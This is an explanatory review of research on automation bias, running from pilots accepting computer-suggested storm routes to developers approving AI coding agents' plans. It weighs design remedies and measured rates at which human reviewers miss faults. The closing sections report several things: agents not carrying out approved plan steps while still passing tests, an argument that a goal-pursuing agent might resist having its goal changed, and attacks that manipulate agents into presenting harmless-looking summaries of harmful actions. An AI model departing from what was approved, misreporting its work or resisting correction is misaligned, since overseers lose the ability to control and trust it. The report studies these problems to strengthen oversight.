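| Staff accepted it | 808 |
| Staff cancelled it, often because it might become acceptable later | 449 |
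| Staff rejected it outright | 104 |

Staff accepted 13 percent of all the proposed routes, 59 percent of those they evaluated, and 89 percent of those they either accepted or rejected outright. They never looked at most of the routes they didn't accept, mainly because they were short-staffed. Alaska's 32 percent may also count unevaluated suggestions as rejections by dispatchers.

Even a carefully defined acceptance rate is a poor measure of judgment. When bad plans are rare, the rate mostly reflects what people do with good ones. Suppose two airlines each receive 1,000 suggested routes, 20 of them dangerous. Dispatchers at one accept 320 good routes and none of the dangerous ones, while dispatchers at the other accept 300 good routes and all 20 dangerous ones. Both airlines have an acceptance rate of 32 percent.

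A high acceptance rate could mean that dispatchers trust the software blindly or that the tool is excellent. A low rate could mean that they are careful, busy, attached to familiar routes or suspicious of the software. A manager at Alaska told Rose that it took a while to convince the dispatchers that Flyways was only an aid. If they rejected good routes for that reason, the airline used more fuel without making flights safer.

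Changes in the acceptance rate are just as hard to interpret. In the first three months of NASA's trial, staff accepted 45 percent of the routes they evaluated. Evans, Sridhar and McNally later reported 65 percent in *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes*. The researchers had improved the tool in the meantime, but staff may also have trusted it more or become choosier about which routes to evaluate. With Flyways, acceptance could also rise because the software has learned dispatchers' habits, good or bad, from the reasons they give when they reject a route. Kwon reports that Flyways' makers filter some of this data to keep the software from merely copying dispatchers.

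The reasons people give for rejecting routes are more informative. In NASA's trial, the main reasons were that a route crossed the flow of arriving aircraft, conflicted with official reroutes, passed too close to weather or entered congested airspace. McNally and colleagues responded to complaints about weather by having the software reject routes through narrow gaps, such as those under 25 nautical miles wide. So some professionals caught the kind of route that four pilots accepted in Case 3. Someone would have to check the accepted routes too to find out how many such routes they missed.

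### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together in many other tasks. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences in performance were converted to standard deviations so that results on different scales could be combined. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

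The outcome depended strongly on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
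| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Because the two reviews agree, the overall pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, although results varied greatly between experiments.

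"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because the researchers identify the winner after seeing the results, whereas an airline has to decide beforehand whether to rely on its dispatchers or its software. The higher of two measured scores also tends to have been helped by luck, for the same reason that an optimiser tends to pick a route whose cost it has underestimated. This could account for a small part of the apparent loss.

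The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 review, combinations fell short of the better performer by 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a set of options. In tasks where people created something, combinations did better by 0.19, but this gain was not statistically significant. A pilot who draws a route is creating something, while a pilot who receives a finished route mainly decides whether to accept it. Showing the plan first may therefore move planning towards the kind of task in which combinations have done worse. The 2026 review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this.

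Average performance is a poor guide when a few mistakes do far more harm than the rest. Suppose a good choice means a northern route in Case 2 and any route except the poor eastern one in Case 3. Across the two cases, pilots who drew their own routes chose well 75 percent of the time, and pilots who saw the computer's suggestion first chose well 80 percent of the time. Always following that suggestion would have worked 50 percent of the time. By this count, pilots with suggestions would do better than those without until storms like the one in Case 3 made up 57 percent of flights. The break-even point of 3.8 percent is much lower because it gives flying between two growing storms more weight than wasting 3 percent of a flight's fuel.

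## Which changes in design reduce the effect?

A good remedy would keep most of the savings from the computer's suggestions while making people less likely to accept a bad one. Even a partial remedy could help. In the break-even calculation where a bad plan costs one flight's fuel, cutting the extra acceptance of bad plans from 30 to 15 percentage points raises the tolerable share of bad suggestions from 3.8 to 7.4 percent.

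Making people wait or answer first reduces their reliance on bad advice, but also on good advice. Other remedies change what the computer displays or how much work it takes to disagree with it.

### Several plans instead of one

Layton and colleagues suggested displaying the best plan from each class of solutions. For the storm in Case 4, the pilot would see the best route to the north and the best route to the south. This should restore the step of generating options, which people can skip when they get a single finished route. They also warned that people might fixate on the displayed plans and not look for others.

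Case 3 also gives reason to doubt that showing a second route helps. Most of the pilots who took the computer's poor eastern route probably had another kind of route on the screen too. Pilot A9 compared the two on turbulence, and having a second route didn't give the pilot a better way to judge them.

If routes must stay 20 miles from a storm, an optimiser's best northern and southern routes may both pass at exactly 20 miles. The pilot can then choose which side to pass on, but not how much clearance to leave. It might be more useful to display the most efficient routes at 20, 40 and 60 miles, so that pilots can see how much efficiency they would lose by staying farther from the storm.

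The diversion study partly tested whether showing several plans reduces the effect, because its recommendations version offered up to three airports. Six of the eight pilots still chose Hanover without considering the traffic. But the aid ranked the airports instead of presenting them as equal options. It also chose all of them with the same formula, which ignored traffic, so a longer list would not have accounted for traffic either.

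The evidence is more encouraging for recommender systems, which suggest items and refine their suggestions as the user criticises them. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* reports three user trials in which people made more accurate decisions when they could choose which of several items to respond to, instead of being given only one. The gain was largest in the first round of suggestions. However, people using a recommender system mainly have to decide which item suits them, while a pilot also has to judge what a storm will do. Seeing several routes doesn't help much in judging the storm if they all depend on the same forecast.

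### A computer that comments on the person's plan

With critiquing, the person proposes a solution, and the computer checks it for mistakes and comments on it. The computer may never display a plan of its own, so the person still has to assess the situation and generate options.

The main evidence comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that can destroy donated red cells. Each antibody targets cells that carry a matching antigen, a marker on the cell's surface. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with test cells that carry known antigens and looks for reactions. If a cell does not react, the patient probably has no antibodies against its antigens, and the technologist can usually rule those antibodies out.

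This reasoning can fail when the patient has an antibody that reacts too weakly to see. A program that rules out an antibody whenever a matching cell fails to react would then eliminate the correct answer. A technologist ruling out antibodies by hand might notice that the reactions were unusually faint and hold off.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared two designs in a 1996 pilot study of 32 certified technologists. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored and criticised their work. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the first design than with the second.

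The technologists had asked for the automatic help, and it covered only parts of the task. So a computer's work may mislead people even when they request it and still have to reach the conclusion themselves. But this comparison had no group working without a computer, so the automatic help may have caused errors, the critiquing may have prevented them, or both.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a related experiment that included the group missing from the previous study, technologists with no decision support. Across four cases, technologists who used a critiquing system misdiagnosed much less often than this group. Chance alone would produce such a difference fewer than five times in a million. Together, the two studies suggest that critiquing works better than either automatic help or no help, but they don't show whether automatic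 help was worse than none.

In principle, a critiquing system could help even with cases outside its competence, because it can detect a skipped step without having the right answer. Flight-planning software might be unable to predict whether two storms will merge, but it could still alert a pilot who has not opened the wind map. It could also detect when a pilot uses the forecast map to plan the first few minutes of a flight, as several did in Case 3.

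People are also better prepared to judge the computer's comments when it critiques a plan they made themselves. A pilot who has just drawn a route knows the reason for each turn and can weigh the computer's objections against those reasons, while a pilot who receives a finished route has to work the reasons out and may not try.

The weakness of critiquing is that people can take a lack of criticism for approval. Pilot S6 drew the poor eastern route in Case 3 without seeing a suggestion from the computer. If the Testbed had checked his route using only its usual model, it would have found nothing wrong, because it recommended the same kind of route. Critiquing would have kept the computer from leading other pilots to that route, but it would not have helped S6 avoid it.

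Wrong objections can do harm too. In Case 1, a system that assessed only fuel use would have flagged every wide detour around the storm as wasteful. A pilot who kept trimming the route until the objections stopped would end up close to the route the computer would have suggested.

Finally, a system that only criticises loses much of the benefit of the computer's search. A dispatcher with 20 flights can't carefully plan a route for each one for the computer to check. One compromise is to let the computer propose a change only when it finds a clearly better route than the person's. NASA's weather-routing tool came close to this.

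### Hints without a recommendation

A planning aid can also help people understand the situation without proposing or criticising a plan. This supports forward reasoning, in which people work from the situation towards a decision. A recommendation instead encourages backward reasoning, in which they start from the computer's answer and check it.

The continuous hints in the diversion study were meant to work this way. Pilots used them during normal flight to prepare for an emergency. By the time the passenger fell ill, many of the pilots with both hints and recommendations already had Casablanca in mind, so the recommendation confirmed a plan they had made themselves. According to Feger and colleagues, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with only recommendations, though the evidence for this difference is suggestive (p = 0.073).

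The preparation was less useful when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Here they had plenty of time and needed an airport near their destination. This difference and the distracting red warnings may be why hints alone did little to keep pilots from choosing Hanover, which was a poor option.

None of the 32 pilots objected to hints, while 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the quick overview of information was the greatest benefit, and even the version with no AI provided that. An airline might therefore get much of the benefit by putting weather, fuel and runway data on one screen. But some pilots found the full table overwhelming, and software that hides or highlights data needs some rule for deciding what is important.

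In their review of earlier work, Feger and colleagues describe two other examples, both from medicine. One system directs pathologists to the parts of an image that may contain a tumour, but doesn't show its estimate of how likely a tumour is. Its designers set it to include doubtful regions, so that a pathologist who finds no tumour in them can be fairly sure there is none elsewhere. The other example, a proposed design for diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which laboratory test would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty.

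A flight-planning tool could use the second idea. If the choice between two routes depends on whether a gap will stay open, the tool could display the latest radar images of the gap or prompt the crew to ask a nearby pilot about it. The crew would then have new evidence instead of another opinion based on the old forecast.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, also favours this kind of support. It concludes that AI that improves people's understanding of a situation is the most useful and the least likely to leave them unprepared when it fails. Recommendations may help if people can easily understand the basis for them, but they can also bias decisions. These conclusions come from research on automation in general, so they don't show how well this support would work for planning routes.

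The drawback of support without recommendations is that people have to find the plan themselves, and they often miss good ones, as some of the sketching-only pilots did in Case 2.

### Warnings about uncertainty

Many pilots who received a finished route in the 1994 experiment showed no sign of considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. A warning about uncertainty might prompt planners to do so. Feger and colleagues note that displaying a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it, but that the figure has to be accurate. A brittle tool may report its highest confidence in the cases it handles worst.

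*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a NASA study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, shows how such a figure changes what pilots check. The study tested the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which recommends where aircraft should land when they can't reach their destinations. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to divert in each scenario.

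The planning tool always displayed a recommended airport and runway, and pilots could always open the information behind the recommendation. One version gave no explanation. A second showed the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 percent, and a third showed both that chance and the reasons for it. The recommended option had an estimated chance of at least 80 percent for half of the aircraft ("low risk" in the table) and 40 to 65 percent for the other half ("high risk").

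| What the pilots did | No explanation | Chance displayed, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the airport's weather report or landing chart, low risk | About 62% | 28–34% |
| Opened the airport's weather report or landing chart, high risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked into another option, low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked into another option, high risk | 73% | 76–78% |

The figure did affect how often the pilots looked into other options. They did so about half as often as before when the chance of success was high, and about as often as before when it was low. With six aircraft to divert, that is a sensible way to save time if the figure is right.

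But the pilots also opened the weather report or landing chart less often, even for high-risk aircraft. They seem to have accepted the planner's estimate of the risk while doubting that it had found the best airport. If the estimate was wrong, they would have been less likely to see the information that could reveal the mistake.

These results allow a rough estimate of how good a warning has to be. Let f be the share of bad recommendations that the planner correctly marks as high risk. Without an explanation, pilots looked into other options about 74 percent of the time. With the chance displayed but no reasons, they did so 76 percent of the time for high-risk aircraft and 38 percent for low-risk ones. They will therefore look into other options at least as often for bad recommendations as they did before if

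0.76f + 0.38(1 − f) ≥ 0.74, or f ≥ 0.95

The planner would have to mark about 95 percent of its bad recommendations as risky just to keep pilots exploring as much in those cases as they would with no figure. This assumes that pilots would treat a bad recommendation as they treated those in the experiment. The estimate also covers only how often pilots explored, not how well. They may have used the time they saved to examine the high-risk aircraft more carefully. If so, a less accurate warning could still be worthwhile.

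A warning must be both accurate and noticed. The National Academies' committee points out that more transparency helps only once people are paying attention to the system. A small uncertainty figure beside a route will do little for a dispatcher busy with another flight.

### Explanations can raise trust without helping people catch errors

The pilots in the NASA study trusted the planner most when it gave reasons and least when it gave no explanation. Greater trust does not necessarily mean better error detection, and the experiment measured only trust. The planner always recommended the best available airport according to its own calculations, so the pilots had no deliberately wrong recommendations to catch.

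The abstract also reports that explanations increased pilots' agreement with the recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Pilots agreed with most of the recommendations in every version, which left little room for an increase, and an experiment with 12 pilots could easily have missed one.

To measure error detection, researchers need to compare how people respond to good and bad plans:

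discrimination = P(accepts a good plan) − P(accepts a bad plan)

Suppose that pilots accept 80 percent of good plans and 40 percent of bad ones, a difference of 40 points. After the designers add explanations, the pilots accept 95 percent of the good plans and 55 percent of the bad ones. They trust the plans more, but the difference is still 40 points, so they are no better at telling good plans from bad.

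In the NASA study, pilots who saw the planner's reasons opened the underlying information and looked into other options about as often as those who saw only the chance of success. The reasons seem to have made pilots feel better about the planner without changing how they examined its recommendations.

Explanations have had mixed results in other studies. According to Feger and colleagues, they often lead people, including experts, to trust a system blindly, although one group of researchers found that they can reduce overreliance under certain conditions. One plausible problem is that an explanation repeats the model's own reasoning. If the Testbed had explained its eastern route in Case 3, it could truthfully have cited the absence of forecast turbulence and precipitation. This would have made the route look better without alerting planners that the storms might grow together.

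Letting people adjust the system can have a similar effect. Some pilots in the diversion study edited the aid's criteria because it had not recommended the airport they preferred. If the aid then recommended that airport, they took this as confirmation, even though their own edits had produced the result. One pilot could not get his preferred airport recommended, and this made him think further about his decision.

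In that study, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what exactly the aid's figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach to the runway. Far fewer asked how the aid weighted its criteria. Explaining what the figures cover would help people find the limits of what the model covers, which is where a brittle tool fails.

A general statement of the model's limits is probably not enough. The pilots in the diversion study heard such a statement, and most of those who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A specific note beside the recommendation, such as "traffic at Hanover not checked", might work better. But designers can write that note only if they have already thought of traffic, and a list of everything the tool leaves out would be too long to read.

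### The work of rejecting a plan

A person can usually accept a computer's route with one action, but rejecting it means finding another route. Even someone who suspects a problem may decide that the extra work isn't worth it. Reducing the work needed to reject a route should make it easier for people to act on their doubts.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of requiring people to correct the errors they find. In an online experiment, 2,784 people each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong. Half the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

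The extra work of entering a value made people reject fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the right ones by mistake. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

For planning, that could still be a bad trade. Accuracy was measured on seven of the ten tables, and four of those seven contained wrong figures. If only two plans in 100 are bad, almost every decision concerns a good plan, so a reluctance to reject plans will look even better on average. But the few extra bad plans it lets through may do much more harm than the unnecessary rejections it prevents.

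Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the computer's answers and a second group correct the rejected ones. An airline could let a dispatcher reject a route with one click and pass the flight to a colleague, though this would take more staff. It would be cheaper to let the dispatcher move one leg of the route and have the software rebuild the rest, but the dispatcher would then need to check the rebuilt route too.

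Small rules can also make rejecting a plan more work than accepting it. For example, an airline might ask dispatchers for reasons only when they reject a route. Asking for reasons after some acceptances as well would even out the work and give the airline a sample of accepted routes to review.

Making a plan easier to reject won't help people who don't see the problem with it. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A route between two storms that may merge is more like an error of this last kind, since it can look fine on the screen.

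Two other simple remedies did not work in this experiment. A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Making the AI's first three figures all wrong instead of all right also made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. This casts some doubt on whether a few early failures in training would keep dispatchers alert, though an airline's training could be much longer and could explain why the tool failed.

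People with less favourable attitudes to AI missed fewer errors, so an airline could have sceptics review its plans. However, the sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics may explain why they missed fewer errors.

### Comparing the remedies

Critiquing has the best direct evidence of reducing professionals' errors, but that evidence comes from a task with more definite answers than flight planning. The other remedies have weaker evidence or have mostly improved something other than how well people detect bad plans.

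| Remedy | What it should restore | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several plans | Comparing different options | More accurate choices with recommender systems; three ranked airports did not prevent poor diversions | All the plans may share the same flaw |
| Critiquing | The person's own planning | Fewer errors in blood banks than with automatic help or no help | More work; people may take silence for approval |
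| Hints without a recommendation | Reasoning from the situation to a decision | Helped pilots prepare for an urgent diversion; unclear protection against a poor one | People may miss good plans; highlighting can mislead |
| Warnings about uncertainty | Asking what could go wrong | Directed pilots' attention to risky diversions, but reduced checking of the underlying data | A wrong "low risk" figure discourages checking |
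| Explanations | Understanding the basis for a plan | Raised pilots' trust; the NASA study did not test whether they caught wrong advice | Reasons from a faulty model can make a bad plan more convincing |
| Easier rejection | Acting on a doubt | People caught more wrong figures when they didn't have to correct them | More good plans rejected; someone still has to make a new plan |

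## What does human approval of an AI agent's plan guarantee?

A person's approval of an AI agent's plan guarantees that someone had a chance to stop it, but not that they would have noticed a serious fault. In the few experiments that come close to measuring this, people missed most of the faults.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as editing files, running commands or booking flights.

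### How people approve plans now

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and writes a plan of which files it will change and how. The developer can accept the plan, ask for changes or, in some tools, edit it before the agent carries it out. Like the pilots who used the automatic version of the Flight Planning Testbed, the developer usually sees a complete plan before making their own.

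Other agents ask people to approve individual actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 percent of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

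People now approve fewer individual actions by coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, for most subscribers, an automated classifier would by default check each action instead of the user having to approve it. It also reported that users had been approving 97 percent of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but rejected 39 percent of plans.

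People therefore seem to examine plans more closely than commands, though some rejections may only be requests for revision. As with Flyways, neither rate measures whether people rejected the right plans or commands.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who used coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

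Skimming a plan can be sensible when the main check comes later. Several of these people expected to inspect the result or knew they could undo it, and one spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. In such cases, approving the plan is closer to giving the agent permission to try it than to confirming that it is sound.

### Do people notice a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this most directly. In the study, 248 online participants worked on six everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5, an early language model. The agent's plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to take them as they were. All said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

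The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them. The last column shows how often the agent got the right result when nobody intervened at any stage.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% |
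| Book return flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87 percent of the time, so their trust in a plan did not indicate whether it was flawed.

The currency task is the clearest failure. The plan put the user's two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the agent left out one transaction every time. The credit card plan is a weaker example because it usually worked despite its flaw, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome.

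Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to about 12 percent, but in the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, it lowered the rate from about 92 percent to under 80. Carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain these results, since 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one.

The participants were online workers in a simulation, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People moving their own money might have checked more carefully. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so it doesn't measure how often current agents write flawed plans. It does show that a neatly numbered plan can look equally convincing whether or not it will work.

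Felder and colleagues studied more realistic plans. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans that Claude Code or Codex, running 2026 models, had written for adding features to a bookmark manager. They reviewed one in the agent's normal plan mode and the other in Waypoint, which marks the plan's assumptions and decisions and lists the tests it must pass.

With Waypoint, review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2. Developers made more requests for tests or evidence (20 compared with 6) and more corrections to what the software should do (15 compared with 7). They also felt more in control and more willing to let the agent go ahead, but they did not score significantly higher on a short comprehension quiz.

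The researchers planted no faults, so their experiment can't show whether the longer review would have caught more of them. All 32 programs built from the approved plans passed every test of the required features, as did 16 programs that the agents built without a plan.

### Faults in finished code and in single commands

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing an agent's finished work. The 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants had been told that passing the checks didn't prove the code was right.

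People fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the faults and beginners 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

In the largest test, which covered approval of commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

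Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where destructive commands couldn't harm them. The announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100 percent of the dangerous ones. These points mostly affect the comparison with the classifier, though, and the testers' own catch rate is very low even allowing for the setting.

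People might read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth command they are asked to approve that day. But the fault in a plan is often something it leaves out, which is harder to spot than a command that deletes files.

### What happens in real code review?

Developers usually propose changes to shared software through a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 61 percent had no recorded review, AI alone had reviewed most of the rest, and people had reviewed only about 16 percent of the total.

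Much of the apparent drop in human oversight reflects which projects use agents. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed 30 percent of the agents' requests and 31 percent of the human ones. People's comments differed more. About a quarter of their comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2 percent on human requests.

Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for up to seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell.

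Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and would have found less to comment on.

Developers' descriptions of their own caution are a poor substitute for such data. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code. But the paper also cites an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed changes labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect on which changes they accepted, while more complex code led them to accept more wrong changes.

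### How much protection does a reviewer add?

The earlier formula for accepted bad plans multiplies the share of plans that are bad by the share of those that reviewers miss. If 2 percent of an agent's plans are bad and reviewers miss 10 percent of those, they approve bad plans in 0.2 percent of all cases. If seeing the agent's plan first raises the share they miss to 40 percent, that figure rises to 0.8 percent.

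These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them for agents' plans. The table also includes the miss rates from the experiments on code and commands to show how much the result depends on the miss rate.

| Share of bad plans missed | Where the rate comes from | Bad plans approved per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Invented | 20 |
| 40% | Invented | 80 |
| 61% | Hidden faults in code | 121 |
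| 86% | Dangerous commands | 173 |
| 100% | No review | 200 |

If reviewers approve 40 percent of bad plans instead of 10 percent, four times as many get through. The agent would have to write a quarter as many bad plans to offset this.

The multiplication is only correct if the miss rate applies to the bad plans that this agent writes. The rate at which a reviewer misses faults in general is the wrong one to use, because the reviewer and the agent don't make their mistakes independently. The reviewer often works from the same information as the agent, so a fact missing from the project's files may be missing from the review too. The plan also directs the reviewer's attention to the parts it covers. And an agent that checks its own work removes the faults that are easiest to find, which are the ones the reviewer would have caught.

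In an invented example of this last effect, 100 of 10,000 plans have an obvious fault and another 100 have a hidden one. The reviewer misses 5 percent of the obvious faults and 75 percent of the hidden ones, so 80 bad plans get through, a miss rate of 40 percent. A better agent then eliminates all the obvious faults, which halves the number of bad plans, but 75 still get through. The miss rate has risen to 75 percent, although the reviewer is just as good as before.

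Anthropic's test shows this kind of overlap. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5 percent of those it let through (6 of 116). If the testers and the classifier made their mistakes independently, a figure this low would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Presumably, some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only 6 more of the 1,053 commands.

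Human review can still be useful. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who is may have information that no classifier has, such as that a folder holds the only copy of some data. How much the review helps depends on how often such knowledge matters and how often people remember to use it.

### An approved plan may not be what the agent does

Approval also can't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks that had a high-quality plan ended with a wrong result. In the Japan trip task, for example, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

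Newer agents do better, but they still depart from plans. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that developers had added to their plans, and the agents had not fulfilled nine of them. One approved plan included a developer's request to compare the finished work with every requirement, but the agent never made the comparison. Another agent's program passed all the researchers' tests even though it left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

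Most plans are good, so even a small failure rate in carrying them out matters. If the agent fails on 1 percent of the 9,800 good plans in the illustration, that is 98 failures, more than the 80 bad plans that get past a reviewer who misses 40 percent of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom use test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Tests help catch errors, but only in the behavior someone thought to test.

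### Separate systems for planning and evaluating

If people are poor at judging a finished plan, other software could help them. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against giving important tasks to a single opaque agent that plans, evaluates its own plan and acts. In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans and others criticise and compare them. People choose among the plans, and further systems carry out the chosen one in limited, accountable steps. This resembles a large organisation, in which the department that proposes a project doesn't also audit it.

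Drexler aims partly to keep goals under human control. A single agent pursuing a goal might resist having it changed, whereas a planning model takes its goal from a prompt that people can rewrite. One reader of the open agency model objected in a comment that separation doesn't ensure human control. A corporation full of decent people can still drift towards bad ends, and organisations are often hard to redirect.

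Separate evaluation addresses some weaknesses of human review. An evaluator that didn't write the plan can check it against the original request, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, the classifier's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. An evaluator can also check every plan, while people might have time for only a few.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had one company's agent review the work of another company's agent. In a pilot with 20 pieces of work, the reviewer made a substantial finding in eight, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent. They also found that their system had recorded some reviews as successful when the reviewer had received only part of the work, so automatic evaluators need to be checked too.

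Separating the planner from the evaluator helps less when both miss the same facts. Two models with similar training could overlook the same fact, and even very different models will miss one that nobody has written down. In Felder and colleagues' interviews, one agent's plan depended on a connection that the company's network did not allow. The restriction appeared only deep in another team's documentation. Another participant said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head".

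People also remain dependent on the machine's choices if they see only the plans it selects. Suppose that each plan has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that the evaluator can't detect, and that the flaw makes the plan look cheaper than any sound one. With a single plan, the person sees a flawed recommendation 5 percent of the time. If the system generates 20 plans independently and recommends the one that looks cheapest, the figure is

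1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

If an agent compares 20 plans and shows a person only the one that looks best, the person may not know that a flaw is the reason it was chosen over the other 19. This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, since real flaws won't always make a plan look best.

It would help if people saw the runners-up, since most of them would be sound and the large difference in price might raise suspicion. It would also help if people wrote down what a plan must achieve and avoid before seeing any, because they would then shape the selection instead of only approving its result.

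### How far does the comparison with flight planning go?

A developer reading an agent's plan is in a similar position to a pilot looking at a suggested route. Both receive a complete plan early. A bad plan looks much like a good one, and the reason to reject it often depends on information the planner didn't have.

AI agents can handle many more situations than the Testbed, which should make brittle plans rarer. That breadth also makes the remaining brittle plans harder to anticipate, because no one can describe an agent's limits as simply as "it treats forecasts as certain". A reviewer who has seen an agent handle a hundred unusual problems has less reason to expect trouble with the next one.

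An agent can also argue for its plan by explaining each step and answering objections, whereas the Testbed showed pilots a line on a map and a few figures. The agent's answers may expose a mistake, but they may also persuade a reviewer to drop a sound objection. Earlier studies found that explanations can increase trust without improving people's ability to detect errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also warns of attacks in which someone manipulates an agent into presenting a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

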